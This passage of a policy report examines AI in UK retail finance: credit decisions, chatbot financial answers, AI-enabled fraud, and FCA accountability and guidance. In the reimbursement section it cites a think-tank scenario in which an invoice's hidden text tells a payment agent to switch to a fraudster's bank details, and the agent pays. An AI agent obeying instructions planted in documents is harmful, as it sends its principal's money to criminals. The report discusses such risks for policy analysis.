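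The argument is plausible, and the lender's existence proves that a firm can work this way. Kim and colleagues did not measure how many of its borrowers other lenders would have refused, or how the borrowers fared afterwards. They also warn that a predatory lender could use the same records to find people in financial trouble and sell them loans they cannot repay. The transactions that help a lender approve someone without a credit history also reveal sex or disability, so it is hard to use them to widen access to credit without risking discrimination.

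### What a refused customer can do

Customers who suspect a bad decision can complain to the firm and then, free of charge, to the Financial Ombudsman Service. They also have rights under data protection and equality law.

Data protection law gives people a right to see the data a firm holds about them and to have mistakes corrected. This is a good remedy for the false debt collection account in the FCA's experiment. Customers can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind a fully automated decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect, such as the refusal of an online credit application.

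Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has let firms make credit and insurance decisions by software alone on nearly any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data. Previously, they could do so only if it was necessary for a contract with the customer, the law authorised it, or the customer had explicitly agreed. Firms relying on the new rules must tell customers about the decision and let them put their case, reach a person who can intervene, and contest the result. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A postcode does not normally count as sensitive, even where it is a good guide to ethnicity. The change probably matters less in lending than elsewhere, since many lenders could already argue that automated checks were necessary for the contract.

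These safeguards cover only decisions made without "meaningful human involvement", a phrase that the data protection regulator's planned code on automated decisions should help to define. In 2024, firms said that hardly any of their uses of AI were fully autonomous. If they were right, the safeguards do not cover most customers affected by AI, because a member of staff approved the model's suggestion. An employee who approves every suggestion without considering it should not count as meaningful involvement, but customers cannot easily find out whether this has happened.

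The Equality Act 2010 applies whether or not a person was involved in the decision. It bans direct discrimination, such as charging someone more because of their race. It also bans indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage and the firm cannot show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Pricing by postcode could be indirect discrimination. An insurer could defend the £1,400 premiums in the example by pointing to the claims, but would find it much harder to defend the £520 in Eastfield. Exceptions in the Act let insurers consider age and disability where they have reliable information about risk.

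A customer can sue for discrimination, and once there are facts from which a court could infer it, the firm has to prove that it did not discriminate. Wachter would assume from the start that a firm's data is biased unless the firm shows otherwise. That would make a big difference, because a customer who is refused now has to find out how the firm treated everyone else, which the firm often does not know either. The FCA asked large motor insurers how they avoided unlawful discrimination, and they said they did not collect data on race or ethnicity. The FCA found no sign of illegal pricing in their answers. But an insurer without such data cannot easily check for indirect discrimination, even though the Consumer Duty requires firms to monitor whether some groups of customers get worse results.

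Andreeva told the committee that equality law forbids lenders to use protected characteristics even for monitoring, which overstates the restriction. The Data Protection Act 2018 allows organisations to use data on ethnicity, health and some other characteristics to monitor equality of treatment, with safeguards. She made a stronger case that lenders would be reluctant to collect the data. After she submitted written evidence on bias, practitioners told her that bankers would not dare to ask customers for this information, even with permission, because the question would look unethical. She suggested that lenders test their models on a shared "golden sample" of data that includes protected characteristics, so that they would not have to ask their own customers.

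## How can chatbots' financial advice and AI-enabled fraud harm customers?

The FCA can act against a lender or insurer that treats a customer unfairly. The committee's other two concerns about consumers, misleading financial advice from chatbots and AI-enabled fraud, are harder for a financial regulator to deal with because the advice comes from technology companies that the FCA does not regulate and the fraud comes from criminals.

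### Where information ends and regulated advice begins

Anyone in the UK may give out information about money, but a business needs FCA authorisation to give regulated advice. The main law distinguishing the two is the Regulated Activities Order 2001, according to informal FCA advice from January 2025 published by the DRCF, a forum of UK regulators. For investments, the distinction depends largely on whether someone comments on the merits of a particular product. "You can pay up to £20,000 a year into ISAs" (tax-free savings and investment accounts) is information, while "At your age, you should put £5,000 into this fund" is advice. Before giving that advice, an authorised adviser must find out enough about the customer to judge whether the fund is suitable.

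The FCA holds that people who use general-purpose chatbots do not receive regulated advice. The usual reasoning is that the company behind the chatbot sells a general question-answering tool, does not present itself as a financial adviser and warns users to check the answers. Insurance Post's *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT* reports that David Geale of the FCA told peers that AI companies were outside its "perimeter", the boundary of what it regulates. He admitted that things start to get "blurry" when people use a chatbot for a recommendation. One peer pointed out that ChatGPT was taking over some of the work of price comparison websites, which the FCA does regulate.

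Fatchett's *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* reasonably argues that the FCA's position deserves serious scrutiny. If a user types in her age, salary and savings and the chatbot names a fund to buy, she has received much the same thing as an adviser's client, regardless of any disclaimer. In July 2026 the Mills Review, the FCA's study of AI in retail finance, recommended that the regulator consider within three to six months whether to cover general-purpose models, according to Scottish Financial News' *FCA weighs AI regulation as review warns of risks to financial consumers*.

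A client who gets unsuitable advice from an authorised adviser can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the firm to pay. If the firm has gone bust, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme may pay instead. Someone who follows bad advice from ChatGPT can use neither. They could try to sue OpenAI, but the sum would probably be too small to justify a lawyer. If their bank had put the same model in its own app, they could complain to the Ombudsman about the bank.

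In an FCA survey, 44% of people wrongly believed that the FCA regulated financial information from AI, and nearly a third thought they could get compensation through the ombudsman or the compensation scheme, according to City AM's *Use AI for investing at your own risk, warns watchdog*.

### How accurate are the chatbots?

In mid-2026 the consumer group Which? asked five free AI tools 15 common questions about pensions, debt, tax, insurance and other money matters. Its experts marked each answer out of 20 for accuracy and four other qualities, such as clarity. Gemini scored highest for accuracy, with 67%, followed by Copilot with 66% and AI Overviews, the summaries in Google's search results, with 61%. ChatGPT and Perplexity both scored 58%.

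A long answer with one wrong figure would lose only some of its marks for accuracy, so a score of 67% does not mean that a third of the answers were wrong. The score also gives little indication of how much money an error would cost a customer. Copilot and AI Overviews both gave capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. A higher-rate taxpayer using the old rate would set aside £2,000 for a taxable gain of £10,000 on shares, but would owe £2,400.

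The travel insurance answers could do more damage. The researchers asked about cover for existing medical conditions without saying they were in the UK. ChatGPT and Gemini replied that insurers look back 60 to 180 days, which is American practice. UK insurers generally ask about at least the past two to five years. A traveller who relied on the American figure and did not mention a heart operation from last year could have to pay a hospital bill herself.

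Other errors were easier to notice. ChatGPT included a product that does not exist in a list of savings rates, and it referred a user asking about lost pensions to the Pensions Advisory Service, which has closed. The tools did much better on questions whose answers are settled and easy to find online, such as how equity release works or how much the state pension is worth.

Google objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample, which is a good reason to ignore the ranking. Perplexity came joint last on those 15 money questions. In an earlier Which? test, from November 2025, it came top of six tools that answered 40 questions on money, law, health, consumer rights and travel, according to Which?'s *Can you trust AI*. But the small sample does not account for the errors themselves, and similar ones have appeared in other tests. In the November 2025 test, answers from ChatGPT and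 Copilot allowed users to put £25,000 into an ISA, £5,000 above the limit, according to a Guardian report cited in PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice*. Raconteur's *Investors warned over inaccurate AI guidance* reports that the comparison site PsyFi Money tested ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity, Gemini and Grok and found flaws in all of them, although ChatGPT scored 82 out of 100.

It is hard to tell from the two Which? tests whether newer models do better, because the tests used different questions and Which? named the products but not the models behind them. OpenAI said its own tests with web search switched on gave different results, and that accuracy was improving in its latest models, including GPT-5.5. A more capable model should be better at asking which country the user lives in, but it will still get savings rates wrong if it relies on an old web page. Some answers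 in the 2026 test drew on Reddit threads and a YouTube video promoting shares.

### How many people ask, and what else they could do

Estimates of how many people use AI for money decisions vary widely. Raconteur reports a Lloyds Bank estimate that more than 28 million adults, about half of all UK adults, used AI tools for financial guidance in a year. That seems high, since Which? found in 2025 that only about half of people used AI to search online for anything. Lloyds may have counted uses as minor as asking what an ISA is. MoneyWeek's *AI in finance* reports that 16% of the 2,000 people surveyed by the comparison site Finder had used AI for stock picks or other investing advice. Finder's figure is the better guide to how many people risk serious losses.

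The best argument for the chatbots is that most of these people would not otherwise see an adviser. According to CMS's *The Mills Review*, only about 9% of consumers receive regulated financial advice. Some of the rest don't need it, but cost is an obvious obstacle. If an adviser charges £1,000 for a one-off review, someone with £5,000 to invest would spend a fifth of it on the fee. That person's realistic alternatives are a search engine, a relative, social media or doing nothing. A free answer that is mostly right could easily be an improvement, especially on questions about paying off debt, which the chatbots handled well.

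The government accepts part of this argument. In *Financial Services*, a written answer to a question about the Which? findings, the Treasury minister Livermore (2025) said that many people lack the support they need with financial decisions and are turning to general-purpose AI for help. Nobody seems to have measured whether this leaves them better or worse off. The tests compare chatbots with experts, but it would be more useful to compare them with what users would have done otherwise.

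The FCA's "targeted support" rules, in force since April 2026, partly address this problem. Individual advice is expensive mainly because the adviser has to study each customer's circumstances. The rules let an authorised firm with the right permission group customers with similar characteristics and make the same suggestion to everyone in a group. For example, a pension provider could suggest that customers in their forties who pay in only the minimum consider paying in more. Customers can complain to the ombudsman if the suggestion is bad for their group.

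Targeted support gives people a cheaper alternative to an adviser, with protection that ChatGPT lacks. But it covers only pensions and investments, so it doesn't help with questions about tax, debt or travel insurance. Firms can also choose not to offer it, and a suggestion made for a whole group will feel less helpful than a chatbot's response to every detail the user gives it. Many people will probably keep using both.

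### How AI changes the cost of a scam

A scam makes money if the average attempt brings in more than it costs. Suppose a criminal pays someone £100 a day to phone 50 people and pretend to be from their bank. Each call costs £2, so if one in 1,000 succeeds, the criminal has to steal more than £2,000 from each victim to make a profit. If software can make the calls for 10p each, the break-even amount falls to £100, and it becomes worth targeting people with very little money. If a cloned voice also doubles the success rate, the break-even amount falls to £50.

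Voice-cloning software needs only a recording of someone speaking to learn to produce new sentences in their voice. Oliver Little of the City of London Police told the London Assembly that AI could turn the "Hi Mum" text message, in which a stranger poses as a child in trouble and asks for money, into a call in a realistic voice. He added that plenty of basic frauds still work, according to EC1 Echo's *Londoners disproportionately targeted by online fraudsters*.

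Criminals can also use image generators to produce a fake passport or payslip without a skilled forger. In a "selfie injection", the fraudster feeds a fake video into an online identity check in place of the picture from the phone's camera. Language models can write fluent messages without the spelling mistakes that used to give scams away, and can keep up hundreds of conversations at once. This could be especially useful in romance scams, where victims make nearly ten payments on average.

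The savings may be smaller than the invented example suggests, because some gangs use forced labour and so have less to gain from automation than criminals who pay wages. A foreword to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, by the fraud-detection companies BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, describes compounds where gangs use trafficking victims to run scams.

### How much UK fraud involves AI

UK Finance's members recorded £1.28 billion of payment fraud in 2025, 4% more than in 2024. Unauthorised fraud, where a criminal makes the payment, for example with stolen card details, fell by 5% to £703.4 million. Authorised fraud, where the criminal tricks the victim into making the payment, rose by 19% to £576.4 million. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that, compared with a year earlier, total losses in the first half of 2026 rose by 8% and authorised fraud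 rose by 22% to £316 million.

None of these figures has a category for AI. They do show that criminals can steal on this scale without it, because losses were higher in 2021, at £1.31 billion, and ChatGPT did not come out until late 2022. If AI had already transformed fraud, the types of fraud that it helps most should have grown, but the results are mixed:

| Type of fraud | How AI could help | Losses in 2024 | Losses in 2025 |
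|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | Fake celebrity endorsements | £158.1m | £221.5m |
| Romance scams | Automated conversations | £31.8m | £39.2m |
| Telephone banking fraud | Cloned voices | £16.7m | £7.9m |
| Card accounts opened in someone else's name | Fake documents and selfies | £19.5m | £16.1m |

Losses to criminals posing as the police or bank staff, another natural use for a cloned voice, were also the lowest since 2020. Each of these trends could have other causes. Fewer people use telephone banking now, and some victims of investment scams take years to realise they were defrauded, so the 2025 total includes scams that started earlier. Identity fraud may also be rising again. Organisations filed over 220,000 cases with the National Fraud Database in the first half of 2026, a record for the period, and *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) attributes the surge to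 identity fraud and account takeover.

The only direct UK count of AI-enabled fraud is based on victims' reports. City of London Police (2026) received 956 reports in the year to March 2026 in which the victim identified AI as a factor, up from 193 the year before. Losses in those cases rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. Investment fraud was the largest category, and victims commonly reported videos in which a trusted public figure appeared to recommend an investment. Some victims believed that criminals had used cloned voices to get past telephone banking security.

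The increase is large, but total fraud losses reported to the police service over the same year were £3.2 billion, according to The Record's *UK account-hack losses surge as new reporting system exposes hidden cases*. Victims therefore linked only about 0.3% of the money to AI. The £3.2 billion exceeds UK Finance's total because it includes all the losses victims report, not just the cases banks confirm. The police also moved to a new reporting service during the year that collects more detail, so better records may explain some of the increase.

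The American figures are higher. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reports that the FBI counted $893 million of AI-related losses in 2025, about 4% of a total of nearly $21 billion. If the same share applied to UK Finance's £1.28 billion, AI would account for about £54 million, compared with about £4 million at the British rate.

Both counts depend on victims noticing the AI, which is less likely when the fake is good. Victims will hardly ever know, for example, whether a language model wrote the email that fooled them. The FBI accepts that its number may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The true share could be many times higher than 0.3%, but nobody has good evidence for a particular figure, and companies that sell fraud detection have an interest in a high one.

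In January 2026, the committee had better evidence for its concern about chatbots than for its concern about AI-enabled fraud. Anyone could check that chatbots gave wrong answers to money questions, and users clearly had no ombudsman to turn to. But there was no evidence that people had lost money as a result, and there still is none. Fraud losses were enormous and well documented, but little evidence linked them to AI. Police and FBI counts have since improved the evidence on fraud more than the second Which? test has improved the evidence on advice. The counts confirm that AI-enabled fraud is real and suggest that it is growing fast from a low base.

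### How banks use AI against fraud

A third of the firms in the Bank of England's 2024 survey used AI to detect fraud. When a customer tries to make a payment, a model compares it with the customer's past behaviour and with known frauds. A large payment to a new recipient from an unfamiliar phone will get a high risk score. Some systems also look at how the customer uses the app, since hesitant typing can be a sign that they are following instructions over the phone. The bank may then let the payment through, show a warning, or hold it while staff call the customer.

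Even an accurate fraud-detection model raises many false alarms, because fraud is rare. Suppose 100 out of a million payments are fraudulent, and the model catches 80 of them while wrongly flagging one genuine payment in 1,000. The bank will stop about 1,000 genuine payments to catch the 80 fraudulent ones, or about 12 for each fraud it catches. It could catch more fraud by lowering the threshold for flagging a payment, but that would annoy many more customers.

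UK Finance says banks stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal. It does not say how much of that was due to AI rather than passcodes, staff and simpler software. It partly credits voice biometrics, which recognise customers by their voices, for the fall in telephone banking fraud. So even if cloned voices have fooled some banks' systems, as victims told the police, the technology may still generally work.

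Authorised fraud is harder to detect because the real customer makes the payment from their usual phone. Investment scams often begin with small payments that look normal, and victims who trust the recipient are likely to ignore the bank's warning. Sharing intelligence with online platforms can help. UK Finance says that when it did so in a trial, a major platform detected 30% more fraudulent adverts.

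### Who pays the victim back

Banks refund almost all victims of unauthorised card fraud. Since October 2024 they have also had to reimburse most victims of authorised fraud, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving firms share the cost. The rules protect individuals, charities and very small businesses that pay into another UK account and claim within 13 months. Banks can refuse claims from customers who were grossly negligent, unless those customers were vulnerable.

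In the first year, victims got back 88% of the losses that the rules covered. Across all authorised fraud, including cases outside the rules, they got back 61% in 2025 and 65% in the first half of 2026. The rules do not cover international payments or transfers between accounts at the same bank. Which? (2026) criticised this gap after both kinds of fraud rose sharply. Victims of investment scams, the most common type of fraud in the AI-related police reports, recovered only 48% of their losses in 2025.

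UK Finance, the banks' trade body, wants technology and telecoms companies to help repay fraud victims, because 66% of authorised fraud cases in 2025 started online and only the banks have to pay. Its members would save money, but the argument also has merit, since a social media company that earns money from fake celebrity adverts currently has little financial reason to look for them.

Chatbots can lead customers to fraudsters as well. After the shoe retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, criminals set up copies of its website, and some appeared in ChatGPT's answers to shopping questions, according to RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*. A shopper who paid one of these sites by bank transfer could still claim under the reimbursement rules, because the fraudster deceived a person.

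The right to reimbursement is less clear if an AI agent makes the payment. RUSI, a think tank, imagines a small business that lets an agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to use new bank details, and the agent pays. The bank could argue that the owner authorised the payment by giving the agent permission to settle invoices. It could also argue that the reimbursement rules don't apply, because they define a scam as the deception of a consumer and the fraudster deceived only software. Shopping through agents is still rare. At the department store John Lewis, agents account for 2.5% of searches, up from 0.3% a year earlier.

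## Do existing rules tell firms who is responsible when AI causes harm?

A disagreement about accountability led to the committee's first recommendation, that the FCA provide practical guidance. The FCA thought its existing rules were enough. Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, said it had "enough regulatory bite" from the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named managers personally answerable. Her colleague David Geale said managers were "on the hook" if AI harmed consumers, and that not understanding a system was no defence.

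Innovate Finance, the trade body for financial technology companies, replied that managers cannot show they control a model they cannot explain. The lawyer Omar Salem complained that the FCA's approach pushed the burden onto firms. The Treasury Committee tended to agree with the critics, and thought that managers' difficulty in proving they understood and controlled AI could be holding back its responsible use.

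The FCA and its critics were partly addressing different questions. The FCA explained whom it would hold responsible, while its critics wanted to know what that person had to do to avoid being penalised.

### A wrong refusal with three causes

Suppose a woman applies for a loan of £10,000 over five years. The lender uses a model bought from a developer and refuses anyone whose estimated probability of default is above 5%. The correct estimate for her is 3%, but a data supplier has attached a previous tenant's unpaid debt to her file. The developer has also just released an update that mistakenly gives too much weight to debts linked to an address, and the lender switched it on without testing it. Under the old version, the false debt would have raised her estimate to 4.5%, and she would still have got the loan. Under the new version, her estimate is 7%, so the lender refuses her.

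If any one of the three companies had done its job properly, she would have got the loan. Instead she borrows elsewhere at 15% a year rather than 8% and pays about £1,900 more in interest.

Under the existing rules, it is fairly clear that the customer should complain to the lender. The law firm Kennedys' *Deploying AI in financial services in the UK* includes assessing eligibility among the uses of AI for which firms must consider customer outcomes under the Consumer Duty. Another law firm, WilmerHale, infers in *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) that firms should test the results for fairness, suitability and foreseeable harm. The lender cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the developer, because a firm that outsources part of its work must still ensure that the FCA's rules are met.

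If the lender rejects her complaint, she can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service. In its 2024 AI Update, the FCA named the ombudsman as one route to redress for harm from AI, according to Mondaq's *The FCA's AI Update*. She may not succeed, though. Lenders have no general duty to lend, so the ombudsman would ask whether this one treated her fairly. An honest mistake about one applicant is not necessarily a breach of the Duty. She also cannot sue the lender for breaching the Duty, because the FCA decided not to give customers that right.

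She has a separate claim against the data supplier. If the supplier is a credit reference agency, the lender must name it when she asks, and she can then have the false debt removed. Credit reference agencies need FCA authorisation, and the ombudsman can consider complaints about them too. Data protection law may also entitle her to compensation.

The developer is much harder to hold responsible. It has no contract with her, and a company does not need FCA authorisation merely to sell software to a lender. In practice, the developer will pay for its mistake only if the lender makes it do so.

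Suppose the developer's update wrongly refused 1,000 people, each of whom lost £1,900. Compensating them all would cost the lender £1.9 million. If the contract limits the developer's liability to a year's fees of £200,000, the lender can recover only about a tenth of the cost from the developer, so Salem's complaint looks strong in this case.

There is still a good argument for holding the lender responsible. It chose the model, it profits from the loans, and it is the only one of the three companies the customer knowingly dealt with. Few customers would complain if they first had to work out which company was most at fault. A big bank can also demand better terms from its suppliers. A small lender buying from a large technology company probably can't, so the FCA's answer, though clear, is rather harsh on such firms.

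### How much a manager has to know

The FCA can take action against a senior manager at the lender if it proves that the firm broke a rule in that manager's area and that the manager did not take the steps someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. "On the hook" is therefore a little too strong, since a manager who took reasonable steps is not liable even if the model went badly wrong. Geale was right that ignorance is no defence. If a head of lending never asked what an update changed, that failure would form much of the FCA's case.

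A case that did not involve AI shows how this can work. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over its disastrous 2018 move to a new IT system. It found that he had not made sure the bank got enough assurance that its main supplier was ready. Relying on the supplier's word did not count as taking reasonable steps. Yet most firms in the October 2026 survey relied on vendor assurances and contracts for third-party AI. Some will also have run their own tests, but the TSB case should worry any manager who relied on assurances and contracts alone.

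Innovate Finance's argument is weaker than it sounds, at least for the invented loan, because the head of lending could have controlled the update without being able to explain the model. Before switching on the update, staff could have run last year's 20,000 applications through both versions of the model. If the new version reversed 600 decisions, they could have checked a sample and would probably have noticed how many of the refusals involved debts linked to an old address. A member of staff could also have reviewed every application with an estimate between 5% and 10%. Managers already answer for many things they could not build or fully explain, such as encryption.

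The objection is stronger when a supplier changes its model without warning or won't let customers test it properly. Even for the simple update, the manager doesn't know whether a sample of 50 files is enough, how often the lender should repeat the test, or whether it can buy a model if the developer refuses to describe the training data. A tribunal can apply the "reasonable steps" standard after something has gone wrong, but the standard does little to help a manager set a testing budget.

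Large banks have more guidance, because the Bank of England issued principles on managing model risk in 2023. Regulation Tomorrow, a law firm's regulatory blog, reports that the Bank deliberately included factors relevant to AI and plans to build on them in 2026. The principles do not cover specialist lenders that are not banks, even if they use the same model to make the same kind of decision.

The FCA was right that its rules identify someone to hold responsible, but managers still had to guess how much was expected of them, as critics said. Guidance can make those expectations clearer, but it would have little effect on the AI developer, which would not have to follow it.

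### What the committee asked for and what the FCA replied

The report recommends that the FCA publish comprehensive and practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to firms' use of AI. The guidance should also cover accountability and the level of assurance expected of senior managers for harm caused through AI.

In its formal reply, which the committee published on 16 April 2026, the FCA pointed mainly to work it had already done or started. According to Regulation Tomorrow, the FCA cited its extensive contact with the industry over the previous year, its services for testing AI, and a new review of AI in retail finance. It also said its 2024 AI Update had set out how the regulatory framework, specifically the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime, applied to AI.

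The AI Update was a poor answer to the committee's complaint about a lack of practical clarity. The FCA had published it in April 2024, ten months before the inquiry opened, so it was already available when the committee complained. The Update explained which FCA rules corresponded to the government's five general principles for AI. A head of lending could learn from it that the Senior Managers Regime applied, but not how many files to check.

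The FCA's actions were more accommodating than this part of its reply. In the same month, it promised a report on good and poor practice in AI later in the year. *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), a Latham & Watkins article republished by LawFuel, says the FCA promised further guidance following the committee's report. According to *AI in asset management*, by the accountancy firm Buzzacott, the FCA asked the industry in May what good practice looked like and repeated in June that it did not intend to introduce AI-specific rules. The committee had not asked for such rules, so the FCA could refuse to write them and still accept the recommendation.

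### Testing AI under the FCA's eye

The FCA runs two services that let firms try out AI with its help. One, the Supercharged Sandbox, is for firms that are still experimenting. It gives them datasets, powerful computers and AI software, which a start-up might struggle to afford. The FCA lists 23 firms in the first group, including the banks Shawbrook and Virgin Money and several small technology companies. It held a two-day showcase of their work in January 2026.

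AI Live Testing is for firms that are ready to use an AI system in real markets. They work with the FCA and its technical partner, Advai, while developing and deploying the system. The lender in the invented case might have used the service to try its new model on a limited number of applicants, while FCA staff asked how the lender would notice wrong refusals. A firm can get an answer about its own system this way, which is an advantage over written guidance. The FCA also learns what goes wrong before it has to advise other firms on how to avoid it.

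The scheme is limited by its small size. The FCA planned two groups of roughly five to ten firms each, though it was willing to take more. Twenty firms would be about one in every 2,000 of the businesses it oversees. Careful firms are also probably more likely to apply than a lender that switches on updates without testing them.

The first group started work in October 2025 and the second in April 2026. The second includes Barclays, Lloyds, UBS and Experian, according to FX News Group's *Barclays, Experian, Lloyds, and UBS chosen by FCA to live test AI*. Experian supplies credit data to lenders, so its participation lets the FCA examine AI at a data supplier as well as at banks.

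There is little evidence yet on how well the testing works. The second group is due to finish by the end of 2026, and the FCA plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027, according to the FCA's *FS25/5*. The evaluation would therefore come after the committee's deadline for guidance. The FCA reported a 49% rise in applications to two of its other innovation services, the Regulatory Sandbox and Innovation Pathways, but higher demand doesn't show that the AI systems coming out of them are any safer.

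### The Mills Review

On 27 January 2026, a week after the committee's report, the FCA launched a review of the long-term effects of AI on retail finance, led by Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. Its topics were the development of the technology, the effects on firms, markets and consumers, and the future of regulation. It excluded wholesale markets, where financial firms deal with each other. The FCA had been telling MPs that its rules were sufficient, but JD Supra's *FCA Studying Impact of AI On Financial Services* reports that the review covered whether the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime were still fit for purpose.

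Firms had about four weeks to respond to the FCA's review. TheCityUK represents the UK's financial and professional services industry. Its response, *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, reported that members wanted targeted clarity on how existing frameworks apply to particular uses of AI, especially where supply chains are complex and some technology providers are unregulated. Some members saw value in non-binding examples based on realistic scenarios, while others wanted the FCA to clarify its rules only where there was evidence of a clearly defined problem.

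This split suggests that fewer firms are waiting for instructions than the committee implies. A firm that has already built its own controls may prefer vague rules to detailed guidance that those controls don't meet.

The review appeared on 6 July. Mills expected people to delegate more of their finances to AI applications, which would first make recommendations and could later manage money within agreed limits. He thought this could help people who rarely switch to better deals or who lack advice and insurance. He also warned that highly personalised products might meet customers' needs better but could bring bias, opaque pricing and manipulation, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026).

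The review supported the FCA's existing position on responsibility. *Embedding Consumer Duty in an AI governance framework*, by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton, says the review emphasised that firms remain responsible for customer outcomes even where AI systems act autonomously. A lender is therefore responsible when an AI agent refuses a loan without human involvement, just as it was for the faulty model.

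Mills was less satisfied than Rusu with the FCA's powers. He told the Financial Times that the regulator would need greater authority to keep up with AI, and he called on the government to examine whether large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude should be subject to financial rules. His view and Rusu's "enough regulatory bite" can both be right, because the FCA has strong powers over lenders and insurers but hardly any over the companies that make the AI. Only the government and Parliament can change that, because the FCA does not decide which activities need its authorisation.

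The FCA responded to the review in stages. Its most general response came in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, a speech Rusu (2026) gave at a Bloomberg event on 19 October. Rusu said the regulator was building the review's recommendations into its current work and becoming an "agentic regulator", as LawFuel reports. Mills had argued that financial regulators would have to adopt AI to match the speed and scale of industry changes.

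The FCA followed with an update on AI agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), on 24 November. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), the FCA reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers when they use agents. It also accepted that AI could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity". The reminder is useful for regulated firms, but Mills was worried about companies on the unregulated side of that boundary. The review had given the FCA three to six months to consider whether to cover general-purpose models, a period that ends in early January 2027 at the latest.

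### The October publication

The FCA's main response to the first recommendation is *AI in financial services: good practice and areas for improvement*, which it published on 19 October 2026, the day of Rusu's speech, and updated on 1 December. The FCA took the paper's examples from its contact with industry, its supervision of firms, and its AI testing services. They fall into three areas, which LawFuel lists as the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers; governance and accountability; and operational resilience, meaning a firm's ability to keep its services running when something breaks.

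*Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026) reports that what it calls the FCA's first detailed paper on AI in financial services found firms' governance lagging behind deployment, with weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. The FCA also warned about "overreliance" on AI providers, according to the headline of Insurance Post's *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers* (2026).

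The Senior Managers Regime already required firms to decide who was responsible for what, so a firm where nobody knew who owned a model may simply have been badly run. Unclear accountability therefore doesn't show that the committee was right about the rules. The weak monitoring is better evidence for the committee, because monitoring was the area where managers had the least idea how much was enough.

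Compared with the recommendation, the publication does well on some points and less well on others:

| What the committee asked for | What the FCA did | Did it meet the request? |
|---|---|---|
| Publication by the end of 2026 | Published in October and updated in December | Yes |
| Practical content | Used examples of good and poor practice at firms | Yes |
| How consumer protection rules apply to AI | Covered the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers | Largely |
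| Accountability and assurance expected of senior managers | Covered governance and accountability | Partly |
| Comprehensive coverage | Concentrated on three areas | Doubtful |
| Guidance | Published examples of good and poor practice | Only in the everyday sense |

The consumer part is largely but not fully met, because consumer protection includes more than the Consumer Duty. For example, lenders must also follow detailed rules on checking whether borrowers can afford to repay. A general example about fair outcomes may help the lender in the invented case notice the mistaken refusals, but it won't show how an AI estimate fits into those checks.

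Part of the difficulty with assurance is that examples of good and poor practice may not show firms how much is enough. If the FCA praises a bank for testing every update on a year of past applications, a small lender still does not know whether a month of applications would be acceptable. Examples of poor practice show what is clearly too little, but there can be a wide range between the poor and good examples, and most managers will be somewhere within it.

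In November, David Rundle of the law firm BCLP argued in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that AI still exposes a gap in senior managers' accountability. Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone welcomed the October publication, calling its findings "a timely reminder that AI is not a regulatory free pass", according to Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*. He thought insurers would need different controls for different uses of AI. The committee wanted more than a reminder, however, because firms already had plenty of reminders that the rules applied.

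### Is it guidance?

The word "guidance" has a technical meaning at the FCA. Formal guidance does not bind firms, but if a firm follows it in the circumstances it describes, the FCA will treat the firm as having complied with the relevant rule. The FCA normally has to consult before issuing formal guidance on its rules.

The FCA's website lists the October publication as "good and poor practice", a separate category from its finalised guidance. FOW (2026), a trade publication, reported in June that the FCA took the same approach in other areas of supervision. According to Regulation Tomorrow, a similar paper from July, on products and services under the Consumer Duty, contained examples to help firms learn from each other, and the FCA said it did not intend them to create new requirements. The October publication does not appear to be formal guidance, with the protection that this would bring,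 although Latham & Watkins calls it guidance and in everyday English it is.

If formal guidance had described how to test an update, and the head of lending had followed it, the FCA could not easily have said later that she should have done more. If the FCA only publishes examples, she can still argue that she did what it had praised elsewhere, which would probably count in her favour. But the FCA could reply that her model was riskier or her customers more vulnerable.

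The examples aren't binding, but firms would be unwise to ignore them. Latham & Watkins expects the FCA to scrutinise firms' use of AI more closely. It advises them to compare each of their uses of AI with the good and poor practices and to have evidence ready of how they meet the FCA's expectations. If the FCA questions a manager, the examples could therefore work much like a rule, even though they would protect her less than formal guidance.

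The FCA can reasonably argue that this approach is faster. It updated the page only six weeks after publishing it, while a consultation on each change would take months. By then, firms could be using AI in ways the guidance did not cover. Some of TheCityUK's members had also requested non-binding examples.

The FCA could, however, issue formal guidance on only the few points about AI that are unlikely to change soon, such as testing a supplier's update before using it to refuse customers, and keep the rest on a page that it can edit quickly. Its guide to financial crime is already formal guidance and contains examples of good and poor practice.

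### The code on automated decisions

An FCA document, however good, would not cover everything the lender needs to know. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard counts five bodies that have produced material on AI in financial services within 18 months, each with its own mandate and legal tools. One gap is data protection. The FCA has been working with the Information Commissioner on a code of practice for AI and automated decisions.

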